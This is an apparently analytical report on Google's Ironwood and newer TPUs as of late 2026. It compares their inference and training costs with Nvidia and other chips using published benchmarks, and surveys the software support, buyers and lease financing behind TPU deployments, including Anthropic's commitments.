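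SGLang's documentation lists Meta's Muse Spark Open among the models that the new version covers, along with models from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and others. Support varies a lot. Some models have accuracy tests, but for Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, the developers had checked only that a small version with made-up weights would compile. A company should check its own model's entry before concluding that SGLang supports it on TPUs.

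### What RadixArk and Inferact add

RadixArk works on SGLang for TPUs, and Inferact works on vLLM with Google and the software company Red Hat. According to LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs*, RadixArk is writing Pallas kernels with Google and porting features such as the shared cache. RadixArk also promises that new open models will run on TPUs the same day they run on GPUs. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in September that both engines offered same-day support mostly for Nvidia chips, with passable support for AMD.

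Much of the engineering is finding waste that wouldn't exist on a GPU. Ibarra and colleagues describe many improvements to vLLM's TPU software, which they credit to the teams at Google and Inferact. Most were for Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights.

A TPU stores numbers in tiles of a fixed size, and for some models the KV cache filled only half of each tile. Engineers rearranged the data and doubled the cache's usable space, from 5,141 pages to 10,283. With 128 requests at once, throughput rose by 16.5%, and the median wait for the first token fell by 95% because requests no longer had to queue for space.

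Another change combined two small messages between chips into one, which saved about 80 microseconds per layer in tests with DeepSeek-V3. The model has 58 layers that send these messages, so this saves about 4.6 milliseconds per pass through the model. Users would notice that difference when a model writes each token in 10 or 20 milliseconds.

Tuning can also help one workload and hurt another. A set of changes for light traffic raised throughput by 9.2% with four requests at a time and long inputs, but lowered it by 5.3% with eight. Sail Research found that the attention block size in SGLang's JAX version mattered far more. The engine processed attention in blocks of 32 tokens, so the chip repeatedly fetched the same data from memory. Increasing the block size to 512 cut the time for one type of attention layer from 1.54 milliseconds to 0.26.

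Large gains from small changes suggest that TPU software for outside customers was still immature in 2026. Many more outside engineers have looked for performance problems in Nvidia's software. TPU performance could improve quickly through software changes alone, so a benchmark from September may be out of date by December.

### Does TorchTPU really make TPUs independent of Google's own software?

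"Native PyTorch" is arguably mostly a new front end, because Google's XLA still compiles every program and the fastest code still depends on hand-tuned kernels in Google's Pallas language. Ibarra and colleagues accept this description and write that the compiler and the important kernels remain specific to TPUs. They use "native" to describe what a PyTorch programmer works with, such as tensors, eager mode, `torch.compile` and the tools for using many chips.

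They reply that fast inference on Nvidia's chips also needs custom kernels. PyTorch on a GPU has its own compiler too, and it is still considered native. They also expect most Pallas kernels from the JAX period to work with TorchTPU after small adjustments.

The reply is convincing about kernels in general, but less so about who can write them. Many more engineers know CUDA and Triton than Pallas, and developers usually release GPU kernels with a new model. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose shapes suit the TPU takes weeks of work to support well. A model with awkward shapes first needs new kernels just to match a GPU, and a limited number of people can write them.

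Coding agents could ease this shortage. Lukyanenko's agents solved a similar problem on a small scale, and Google offers a preview of agents that write and tune Pallas kernels. Helion might also help because programmers can use it for both GPUs and TPUs, though each chip may still need its own tuning.

The dependence on XLA is harder to remove. If XLA compiles a model badly, a customer can write a Pallas kernel to get around the problem, but Google will usually have to fix the compiler itself. Meta can manage this dependence better than most customers because it can design its models to suit the matrix unit and its engineers helped write TorchTPU. A smaller company that wants to serve a newly popular open model will depend on Google, RadixArk or Inferact to tune that model first.

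## Are TPUs cheaper to run than Nvidia's chips?

TPUs are often cheaper to run than Nvidia's chips, but not always. In tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in September and November 2026, Google's Ironwood usually processed more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs when both kinds of chip used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia did better in some comparisons where its GPUs used 4-bit numbers, and its new Rubin systems are probably cheaper than Ironwood for fast agent work. The TPU results rely on estimated prices because Google's prices to buyers are private.

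### The cost of a million tokens

The usual measure is the cost of processing a million tokens:

cost per million tokens = (hourly cost ÷ tokens per hour) × 1,000,000

A chip that cost $2 an hour and processed 1,000 tokens a second would handle 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about 56 cents per million. A slower chip can still cost less per token if its hourly price is low enough. At $1.20 an hour, a chip that processed 800 tokens a second would cost about 42 cents per million.

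Performance per dollar is the inverse of cost per token, which makes the percentages easy to misread. A chip with 50% better performance per dollar processes 1.5 times as many tokens for the same money, so each token costs two-thirds as much (1 ÷ 1.5), a reduction of one third. Halving the cost requires 100% better performance per dollar.

A comparison also has to hold the speed for each user fixed, because a chip's cost per token depends on how many people share it. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and can serve either 10 users at 100 tokens a second each or 100 users at 40 tokens a second each. With 10 users, it processes 1,000 tokens a second at a cost of 56 cents per million. With 100 users, it processes 4,000 tokens a second at 14 cents per million. A seller could therefore claim a fourfold cost advantage over a rival's identical chip by testing its own with 100 users and the rival's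 with 10.

SemiAnalysis therefore runs each system with different numbers of simultaneous requests, plots cost against speed, and compares chips at the same speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5.2*, for example, ranks hardware at 50 tokens a second per user and leaves out any system not measured at that speed. The right speed depends on the product. Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, so it may be fine for a chatbot. But a coding agent that has to write 10,000 tokens before anyone sees the result would take more than eight minutes at that speed, and less than two at 100 tokens a second.

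### The September test

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first Ironwood results from InferenceX, its open-source benchmark. Ibarra and colleagues compared the chip with two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and the newer B300. All three ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open Chinese model, in FP8. Each request was a single question with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and no two requests shared any text.

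| Condition | Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second per user | Cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| 20 tokens a second per user | Tokens a second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| 20 tokens a second per user | Cost per million tokens (derived) | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Median response in 20 seconds | Cost per million tokens | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

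The headline figure of "up to 50%" better performance per dollar comes from the slowest speed in the table. At that speed, Ironwood processed 50.4% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. At 100 tokens a second, its lead over the B200 was about 23%. At a median response time of 20 seconds, the lead was about 8%, and at around 30 seconds the B200 was cheaper.

The TPU's big lead also came with a longer wait for the first token. With 256 requests at once, that wait averaged 5.4 seconds on the TPU, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. A company that needs a quick first response would have to run fewer requests at a time on the TPUs, which would raise their cost per token.

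These costs count input tokens as well as output. With 8,000 tokens in for every 1,000 out, the chip processes nine tokens for each one it writes, so $0.181 per million tokens processed is about $1.63 per million tokens written. This doesn't change which chip is cheaper, but it means these figures aren't comparable with the output prices on an AI company's price list.

### Where the prices come from

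Ironwood comes out cheaper per token than Nvidia's B200 mostly because SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs less per hour. At 100 tokens a second per user, the published costs imply that an Ironwood chip processed about 14% fewer tokens than a B200.

The hourly prices are estimates of total cost of ownership, which spreads the purchase price over the machine's life and adds running costs such as electricity. SemiAnalysis's *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* lists $1.73 an hour for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300 for a very large cloud company that owns its machines. It lists the rack versions, the GB200 and GB300, at $1.86 and $2.31. These four figures come from a July 2026 price survey and SemiAnalysis's cost model. SemiAnalysis's September results imply about $1.21 an hour for an outside company that buys Ironwood TPUs.

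Google pays less than outside customers do. Ibarra and colleagues put its internal cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, which raises Ironwood's largest lead over the B200 from 50.4% to 76.7%. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* notes that the difference shows how far Google could cut its price to outsiders. The 76.7% figure doesn't apply to Meta and other customers, since they can't buy at Google's cost.

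The result is quite sensitive to the $1.21 figure. At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood would lose its advantage over the B200 if it cost more than about $1.48 an hour. At 20 tokens a second, the limit would be about $1.82. The rough estimate of $1.32 or more per chip-hour for Meta's possible lease from Crux AI isn't directly comparable, because it includes Crux's profit. It should be compared with the price of leasing Nvidia chips, which would also include the owner's profit.

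Most customers can't check the TPU price. Spheron's *Google TPU v7 Ironwood vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) found that Google still hadn't listed a public price for Ironwood more than two months after its general release. Spheron rents out Nvidia GPUs, so it has a reason to point this out, but the missing price is still a problem for small customers.

An earlier comparison favored Nvidia. Aigazine reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put the cost of Google's TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood, at $5.13 per million tokens, compared with $1.06 for Nvidia's older H100. Artificial Analysis used public rental prices and a speed of 30 output tokens a second per request. The TPU rented for only $2.70 an hour, but it processed so few tokens at that speed that each one cost almost five times as much as on the H100. This result doesn't contradict the September one, because the chip, software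 and prices were all different.

None of these figures includes the cost of switching. If a company spends $50 million a year on inference with B200s and could cut its bill by 18%, it would save about $9 million, enough to pay a team to move and retune its models. A company that spends $500,000 would save about $90,000, which might not pay for one engineer.

### What the September test switched off

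Ibarra and colleagues call the September test "apples-to-apples" because all the chips used the same number format and serving method. This is a reasonable way to compare hardware, but it meant turning off three features that worked better on Nvidia's systems at the time: FP4, disaggregated serving and speculative decoding.

Disaggregated serving splits the work of answering a request between two groups of chips. One group handles prefill, in which a language model reads the whole prompt, and the other handles decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. Prefill keeps the multipliers busy because the model can process thousands of input tokens together, while decode spends most of its time reading weights from memory. If the same chips do both, a long prompt from one user can delay other users' answers. With separate groups, the operator can tune each group for its own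 job and adjust its size, but the system has to move each user's KV cache from the prefill group to the decode group.

Google had used disaggregated serving in its own services for years, but its software for outside customers wasn't ready in September. Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwoods without disaggregated serving to an Nvidia GB300 rack with it. The two were competitive at short and long response times, but Nvidia's performance per dollar was about 30% better at response times in between.

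Nvidia's 30% lead in that comparison was based on Google's internal TPU cost of $1.03 an hour. An outside buyer pays about $1.21 and so gets roughly 15% fewer tokens per dollar, which would widen the lead to a little over 50%. A customer choosing in September between a GB300 rack with its best software and an Ironwood system could therefore have found Nvidia considerably cheaper for some workloads.

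Speculative decoding, which uses a small model to guess tokens ahead, was also off for every chip. It uses multipliers that would otherwise sit idle waiting for data from memory, and it doesn't change the large model's output. Ibarra and colleagues list it as the first thing Google's team needed to improve. They expected Ironwood to keep its advantage once both sides used these features, but in September that was still a forecast.

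The choice of test probably helped the TPU as well. Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model to tune and concentrated on requests of this one size. Engineers from Google and Inferact spent hundreds of hours making it fast. Nvidia's engineers tune their software for benchmarks too, so this wasn't unfair. But the result is for a model that Google prepared, and a customer's own model may do worse on Ironwood.

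### The November tests of AI agents

The September requests resembled unrelated questions sent to a chatbot. An AI agent may instead call a model hundreds of times in one task, and each call includes everything that has happened so far. SemiAnalysis built a second benchmark, AgentX, to test this kind of use.

AgentX replays recordings of real coding sessions. According to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, the first set came from 393 sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shared. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Nearly all of that input usually repeats the previous request, so the system can reuse its KV cache. AgentX therefore tests whether a system can store a huge number of conversations and find the right one quickly, which the September test did not.

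On November 5, Shan and colleagues published AgentX results for Ironwood on four open models. The table gives each result for an outside customer paying for the chips.

| Model | Format used on the TPU | Result per dollar | Submitted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 4-bit weights | Competitive with Nvidia | RadixArk |
| GLM-5.2 | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens as B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8, at 60 to 300 tokens a second per user; behind Nvidia in FP4 | Not named in the article's summary |
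| Qwen3.5 | FP8 | Ahead of GB300 in FP8 at every speed; level with GB300 in FP4 | Not named in the article's summary |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens as GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; competitive with GB300 | Inferact |

RadixArk and Inferact both develop TPU software with Google, so they wanted these results to look good. They also know the software better than almost anyone, so a typical customer might not match their results at first.

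The Qwen result used disaggregated serving, which TPU customers had lacked in September. The software was llm-d, an open-source system that spreads inference across many machines. On October 20, Lohmeyer and Horgan (2026) announced a version for both TPUs and GPUs in *llm-d 1.0, an open source stack for distributed inference*. This version sends each request to a machine that already holds the part of the cache the request needs. Ibarra and colleagues had expected the gap to close, and on this one model it did, within about two months.

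The most relevant result for Meta is probably the one for Muse Spark Open, because it is Meta's own model and runs on SGLang, the engine through which Meta uses TPUs in production. It is also the least impressive result, since "competitive" doesn't suggest a large saving. Shan and colleagues explain that Meta designed the model's architecture with GPUs in mind, which put Ironwood at a disadvantage. Meta could design its next model to suit both kinds of chip. For now, though, the result better fits the idea that Meta wanted additional chips than the idea that TPUs would greatly reduce its costs.

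About six months before Ironwood's first AgentX result, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, remarked on a podcast that other chipmakers weren't showing their performance on InferenceX. After that result, on Qwen3.5, beat a GB300 rack running FP4, Nvidia assigned engineers and AI agents to work nights and weekends on a response, according to Shan and colleagues. Ironwood in FP8 still processed 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar at most speeds as Nvidia's first counter-submission, which was also in FP4.

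That 64% lead and the statement that the two systems are level on Qwen probably describe different dates, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Shan and colleagues write that disaggregated serving "restores parity" with the GB300 in FP4, which suggests that Nvidia had improved its result again in the meantime. They also think Nvidia could regain a slight lead in FP4 with enough work, but not in FP8 for certain models. Because results are changing this fast, a buyer should probably treat a lead of 10% or 20% as a tie.

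### FP8 against FP4

Much of the argument over these tests is about whether it is fair to compare Ironwood in FP8 with an Nvidia GPU in FP4. Ironwood has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic, while Blackwell GPUs run FP4 much faster than FP8.

An FP4 number has four bits, so it can take only 16 values. In the usual version, the positive ones are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a wider range, the software divides the model's weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale factor, but within a block every weight must round to one of these values. A weight of 2.4 becomes 2, an error of about 17%. The usual FP8 format has a value at 2.5, so the error is about 4%.

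Many of these errors cancel out, because each result in a neural network adds up thousands of products. Those that remain may cause the model to make more mistakes, and how many more depends on the model and the task. A small loss of accuracy might not matter in a program that sorts customer emails, but it could matter in an agent that has to get 200 steps right in a row. Developers can reduce the loss by training the model to work in 4 bits from the start.

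In exchange, FP4 halves the memory that the weights occupy and the time needed to read them. On a chip with FP4 circuits, it also speeds up the multiplication. Ironwood can't get that speedup, but it can still save memory and reading time by storing weights in 4 bits and expanding them to a larger format just before it multiplies. It could run Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights this way.

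SemiAnalysis has defended comparing chips in the same number format and in different ones. For TPUs, Ibarra and colleagues call FP8 against FP8 the fair comparison because neither side loses quality. But SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* compares Nvidia's B300 in FP4 with its older H100 in FP8 and finds that the B300 has 12 times the performance per dollar. It calls this the "honest way to compare what an operator can actually deploy today," though not a controlled test of the chips.

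By that second standard, which is more useful to a buyer, Nvidia wins on GLM-5.2 if the customer can accept the FP4 version's accuracy, and Ironwood wins otherwise. The FP8 results also understate the B300's value, because it costs 31% more per hour than the B200 and much of that premium pays for faster FP4 arithmetic. In September's FP8 test, the B300 delivered almost no extra throughput over the B200 at 20 tokens a second per user.

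FP4 can also change the order among Nvidia's rivals. SemiAnalysis ranks AMD's MI355X first among GPUs for GLM-5.2 with FP4, at 10,382 tokens a second and $0.040 per million tokens. With FP8, Ironwood beat the MI355X on the same model.

### How far to trust SemiAnalysis

Almost all of the public evidence that Ironwood is cheaper comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells estimates of chip shipments and costs and advertises them in both of its articles on TPU performance. SemiAnalysis has also told potential customers that its institutional clients got early warning of the TPU's rise, which it described as a big opportunity in AI stocks. It had predicted that outside sales of TPUs would matter, so good TPU results help its reputation. Its tone isn't neutral either, since it uses a section of the November article to advise Huang on how to run Nvidia.

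There are still decent reasons to take the speed measurements seriously. The benchmark's code is public, and SemiAnalysis credits engineers from Nvidia and AMD with helping to build AgentX. Nvidia has worked to improve its own score, which suggests that it considers the test important. If the TPU speeds were badly wrong, Nvidia would have the motive and the expertise to show it.

The September TPU results are harder to reproduce than the others because they came from a private test version of TorchTPU and SemiAnalysis's own copy of the benchmark. The prices are even harder to check, since only paying customers can see the full cost model, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has more reason to try different prices first than to question the speeds. If an Ironwood costs an outside buyer $1.50 an hour, Nvidia's B200 is slightly cheaper at 100 tokens a second per user, even if SemiAnalysis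 measured every speed correctly.

Google is also no longer the only company with a lead over the GB300. Faisal reports that Amazon submitted its Trainium3 chip to AgentX on November 25 and that the chip reached up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar. Those results are a preview too, and the comparison did not include Nvidia's newest systems.

### What Rubin changes

Ironwood and Blackwell both reached customers before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Nvidia now says Rubin systems are generally available through cloud companies, so a customer choosing at the end of 2026 may compare Ironwood with Rubin.

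In August, Koparkar (2026) announced in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that a Rubin rack had processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Nvidia ran the test itself, using AgentX's recorded sessions. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* adds that the model was DeepSeek V4 Pro and that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. The "up to" matters because the ratio can become very large at a speed that the older system can barely reach.

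Nvidia published better-documented figures in November from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that includes agent work. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, gives the conditions for Kimi K3, with a minimum speed of 50 tokens a second per user:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
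| Tokens a second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Speed per user (tokens a second) | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens a second per kilowatt (derived) | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens a second per GPU (derived) | 1,294 | 46 |
| Wait for the first token, slowest 10% of requests | At least 4.7 seconds | At least 2.3 seconds |

Rubin's advantage was 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per GPU. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result was provisional.

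Each Rubin GPU handled 32 requests at once, while the GB300 system handled only one per GPU, which is very inefficient. At a lower minimum speed, the GB300 system could have served more requests at once, and Rubin's advantage would probably have been much smaller. The elevenfold gain is therefore relevant mainly to buyers who need 50 tokens a second from a very large model.

There is no direct comparison between Rubin and Ironwood here, but a rough one is possible. On Kimi K3 in AgentX, Ironwood was about level with the GB300 per dollar. If Rubin really does 28 times as much work per GPU as the GB300, it would be cheaper than both for the same work at any price below about $65 an hour, which is 28 times the GB300's $2.31. No plausible price is that high. Even if Rubin did only a fifth as much work as claimed, it would still be cheaper at any price below about $13 an hour.

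This calculation combines two benchmarks, which is its weak point. The GB300 may have done much better in AgentX than in MLPerf Endpoints, in which case Ironwood did better too and Rubin's real lead is smaller. Still, Rubin is very probably cheaper than Ironwood for fast agent work on the largest models. For slower work, or for models that fit easily on a few older chips, it is unclear which chip is cheaper.

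Google's competitor to Rubin is the TPU 8i, which does have FP4 circuits. If Google's claim of 80% better performance per dollar held for SemiAnalysis's September test, the cost at 100 tokens a second per user would drop from $0.181 to about $0.10 per million tokens. But Spheron (2026) found no independent benchmarks of the 8i in June, and SemiAnalysis was still planning to test it in September. Ibarra and colleagues, who know the hardware well, "strongly believe" that the 8i will be competitive with Rubin, but they made this forecast before Nvidia's November results and without measurements of the 8i.

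### Training

There is less public evidence on the cost of training. The main benchmark, MLPerf Training, also from MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy, but not what the training costs.

The training cost is the number of chips, times the hours they run, times the hourly price per chip. According to NVIDIA (2026), 1,024 GB300 GPUs trained the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in 8.03 minutes in the November round. That is about 137 GPU-hours, or $317 at SemiAnalysis's price of $2.31 an hour. The same number of Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes, so Rubin would be cheaper if it cost less than about $4.48 an hour. At $1.21 an hour per chip, 1,024 Ironwoods could take up to 15.3 minutes without exceeding the GB300's cost.

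TPUs can therefore take much longer to train a model and still cost less. Nvidia's claim to have the fastest time on all seven tests matters less for cost than it sounds. Nvidia set the fastest DeepSeek-V3 time with 10,240 GPUs, and a company can finish sooner by using more chips. With equal numbers of chips, Rubin's speedup over the GB300 was a more modest 1.4 to 2 times.

Nvidia was the only company whose chips had results on all seven tests. Google (2026) published 10 results in the same round, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, which Google also rents out. The headline of Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, describes Google as keeping pace with Nvidia. In June's round, by contrast, the table Wccftech published showed no rival submission for DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss 20B or Llama 3.1 405B.

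Google has been more reluctant to enter MLPerf's inference tests. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google left Ironwood out of the v6.0 round and submitted only the older TPU v6e (Trillium). Companies sometimes skip benchmarks they expect to lose, but Google's inference software for outside customers was also unfinished at the time.

Customers' choices may be the best evidence on training costs. Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic, the largest outside user of TPUs, uses them mainly for training. Anthropic knows what it pays and can test the chips on its own models, so it has better information than any public benchmark provides. But computing power is scarce, and a company may buy the chips it can get even if others would be a little cheaper.

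## Who else is buying or leasing TPUs?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reserved far more TPUs than any other outside customer. Oracle and Crux AI are buying TPUs to rent out, and OpenAI reportedly plans to buy some. Google counts more than 100 significant TPU customers, but Anthropic accounts for about 90% of the outside capacity whose size is public.

### Anthropic's orders

In October 2025, Anthropic, which had already used TPUs for several years, agreed to take up to one million of them. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* values the agreement at tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic also ordered $21 billion of Ironwood TPU racks from Broadcom in 2025, and some or all of these may count toward the million chips.

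A much larger expansion followed in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) called it the company's "most significant compute commitment to date." CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes a Broadcom filing that puts it at about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that this is in addition to the gigawatt due in 2026 under the October agreement. The total of 4.5 gigawatts is 12 times the lease that Meta is negotiating with Crux. It would power about 4.1 million Ironwoods, or fewer chips if the newer ones due from 2027 use more power.

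The cost became public on October 26 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, added up the TPU-related items and got roughly $400 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic amended the filing a week later, raising one of the items, its minimum spending with Google Cloud, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

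| Commitment | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases of TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Signed, and all for TPUs |
| Minimum spending with Google Cloud | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Signed, but the share for TPUs is not public |
| More TPU capacity from Google and other providers | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic has committed to buy it, but the amount is an estimate |

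With the amended figure, the total is between $407.5 billion and $432.5 billion. In the very unlikely case that Anthropic spent none of the Google Cloud money on TPUs, it would fall to between $286 billion and $311 billion. Still, "roughly $400 billion" is closer to an upper limit than to a measured amount of TPU spending.

Anthropic can't easily get out of its minimum spending commitment to Google Cloud. If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, and it can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, although Google has to deliver the capacity before it gets the money (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

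The TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 is less certain. Its cost depends on prices, how much capacity the suppliers deliver and how Anthropic deploys it, so Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of commitments. Omitting the estimate affects the calculated TPU share of Anthropic's computing budget. Parekh puts that share at about half of a total close to $800 billion, but the amended filing gives a total of $895.4 billion. If that total also excludes the estimate, the TPU share is about 40%, even with all of the Google Cloud minimum included.

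These figures have also changed quickly. On October 1, Reuters reported that Anthropic's prospectus put its five-year TPU lease at $125.2 billion (published by KSL as *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*). A version of the prospectus filed later that month added $36 billion.

### Who owns Anthropic's chips

Anthropic probably owns very few of the TPUs it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Even the racks it ordered from Broadcom in 2025 may therefore belong to someone else.

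In at least two large deals, the TPUs belong to a special purpose vehicle, a company that investors set up for a single transaction. It borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for one such vehicle, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The TPUs were reportedly for data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Augment found no public confirmation that month that the deal had closed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* later listed the vehicle with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

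Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced a second, bigger deal on the same day as Anthropic's filing, for chips due from 2027. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, another Reuters story, calls it one of the largest debt deals of the AI boom. The chips are almost certainly TPUs, because Broadcom describes the deal as part of the capacity agreement it had already announced with Anthropic. Broadcom doesn't mention Google, though, and calls the chips XPUs, its own term for custom AI chips.

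Broadcom supports both vehicles by guaranteeing part of the chips' resale value. Suppose that when the lease ends, a vehicle still owes $2 billion to its senior lenders, who have the first claim on the chips, but the used chips sell for only $1.2 billion. Under a typical guarantee of this type, Broadcom would pay the remaining $800 million. Broadcom therefore takes on much of the risk that newer chips will make these TPUs nearly worthless after five years.

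Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for the rent. Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, a promise to pay later, instead of a quarterly lease payment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can never draw the loan as cash, and that the 9% annual interest is added to the debt every quarter. A five-year note covering $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.56 billion.

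Some of the notes could convert into Anthropic shares, which would make Broadcom a part-owner of its customer. Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its share sale, according to KSL's October 1 story. Anthropic also warned investors that Broadcom, as both its supplier and its lender, has potential conflicts of interest that might affect Anthropic's access to computing.

### Fluidstack and the bitcoin miners

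Anthropic houses some of its leased chips in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. In its filing, Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct and names Fluidstack, a small cloud company, as a provider of data center development and operations. The first of these buildings opened in 2026. They may hold TPUs or the Nvidia, AMD and Amazon chips that Anthropic also uses. Some of the building and power contracts run for 20 years, while the Broadcom chip leases run for five, so Anthropic could replace its TPUs with another company's chips long before those contracts end.

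Google helped Fluidstack get its first large sites. Bitcoin miners had land with big power connections, which AI companies wanted, but a miner that builds a data center has to borrow heavily, and its lenders want a tenant who is certain to pay. Fluidstack was too young and too small to reassure them, so Google promised to cover its rent if it couldn't pay.

Two miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, announced the terms in August and September 2025. Google guaranteed up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to TeraWulf for a site in New York State and received rights to about 14% of TeraWulf's shares. It guaranteed another $1.4 billion for a Cipher site in Texas in return for rights to about 5.4% of Cipher's shares.

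Google pays nothing under these guarantees as long as Fluidstack pays its rent. If Fluidstack failed, Google would owe rent on buildings it doesn't own, but it could presumably find a use for them during a shortage of data centers. The guarantees are not TPU sales, and they don't prove that a site will hold TPUs, although press reports linked the New York site to TPUs. TeraWulf has since taken on a larger role in Anthropic's expansion. Cape Fear Advisors includes TeraWulf's 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky among the commitments that Anthropic's suppliers have disclosed.

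### OpenAI

OpenAI's purchase is only a reported plan. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* relied on one unnamed person, and the publication could not learn the financial terms. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026). The number of chips, any delivery date, and the owner of the buildings they would go into are not public.

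Parekh points to a job listing that is better evidence that OpenAI is serious. The listing is for an engineer to lead the work of optimizing OpenAI's most advanced models for TPUs, in both training and inference. A company could make this hire either to prepare to buy TPUs or to get more out of rented ones.

OpenAI began renting some TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025. When the press reported this, OpenAI said it was an early test and that it had no plans to use TPUs at scale. Buying TPUs would be a much bigger commitment than renting them.

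Any purchase would probably be small compared with OpenAI's other orders. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems in place or planned through 2030, with an option to expand to about 16. A gigawatt of TPUs would be about a twelfth of the lower figure. OpenAI also developed its own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom and plans to start using it by the end of 2026. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip team, used to work on TPUs at Google. Bloomberg's story, reprinted by Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), describes the plan as part of an effort to add processing power quickly in several ways.

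### Oracle

Oracle announced on October 27, 2026, that it would offer the TPU 8t and 8i in its cloud from 2027. Unlike OpenAI's plan, this one is official. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that Oracle is buying the chips, so it will house them and charge customers to use them. Oracle has not published the number of chips or the price.

The users will be large customers that Oracle and Google share, according to the same report, which doesn't name them. Parekh hints that OpenAI could be one, which is a reasonable guess because OpenAI is Oracle's most important AI customer. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts roughly $300 billion of AI computing contracts for Oracle, all from a single deal with OpenAI. If OpenAI does get its TPUs through Oracle, that week's two pieces of news describe some of the same chips.

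### Crux AI

Crux, Blackstone's joint venture with Google, is the only one of these companies that exists to lease out TPUs. Google sells Crux the chips and, because Alphabet is a minority partner, will also share in the profit or loss from leasing them.

Crux's business depends on the gap between what the chips cost and what tenants pay over several years. Blackstone's $5 billion of equity and the existing $22 billion loan come to $27 billion. If all of it pays for the first 500 megawatts, each megawatt costs $54 million, and the 375 megawatts Meta wants would cost about $20 billion.

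A five-year lease worth exactly $20 billion would therefore only return Crux's money, leaving nothing for interest, electricity or profit. Crux would have to charge Meta considerably more, or bet that the TPUs will still earn money after five years, in 2032.

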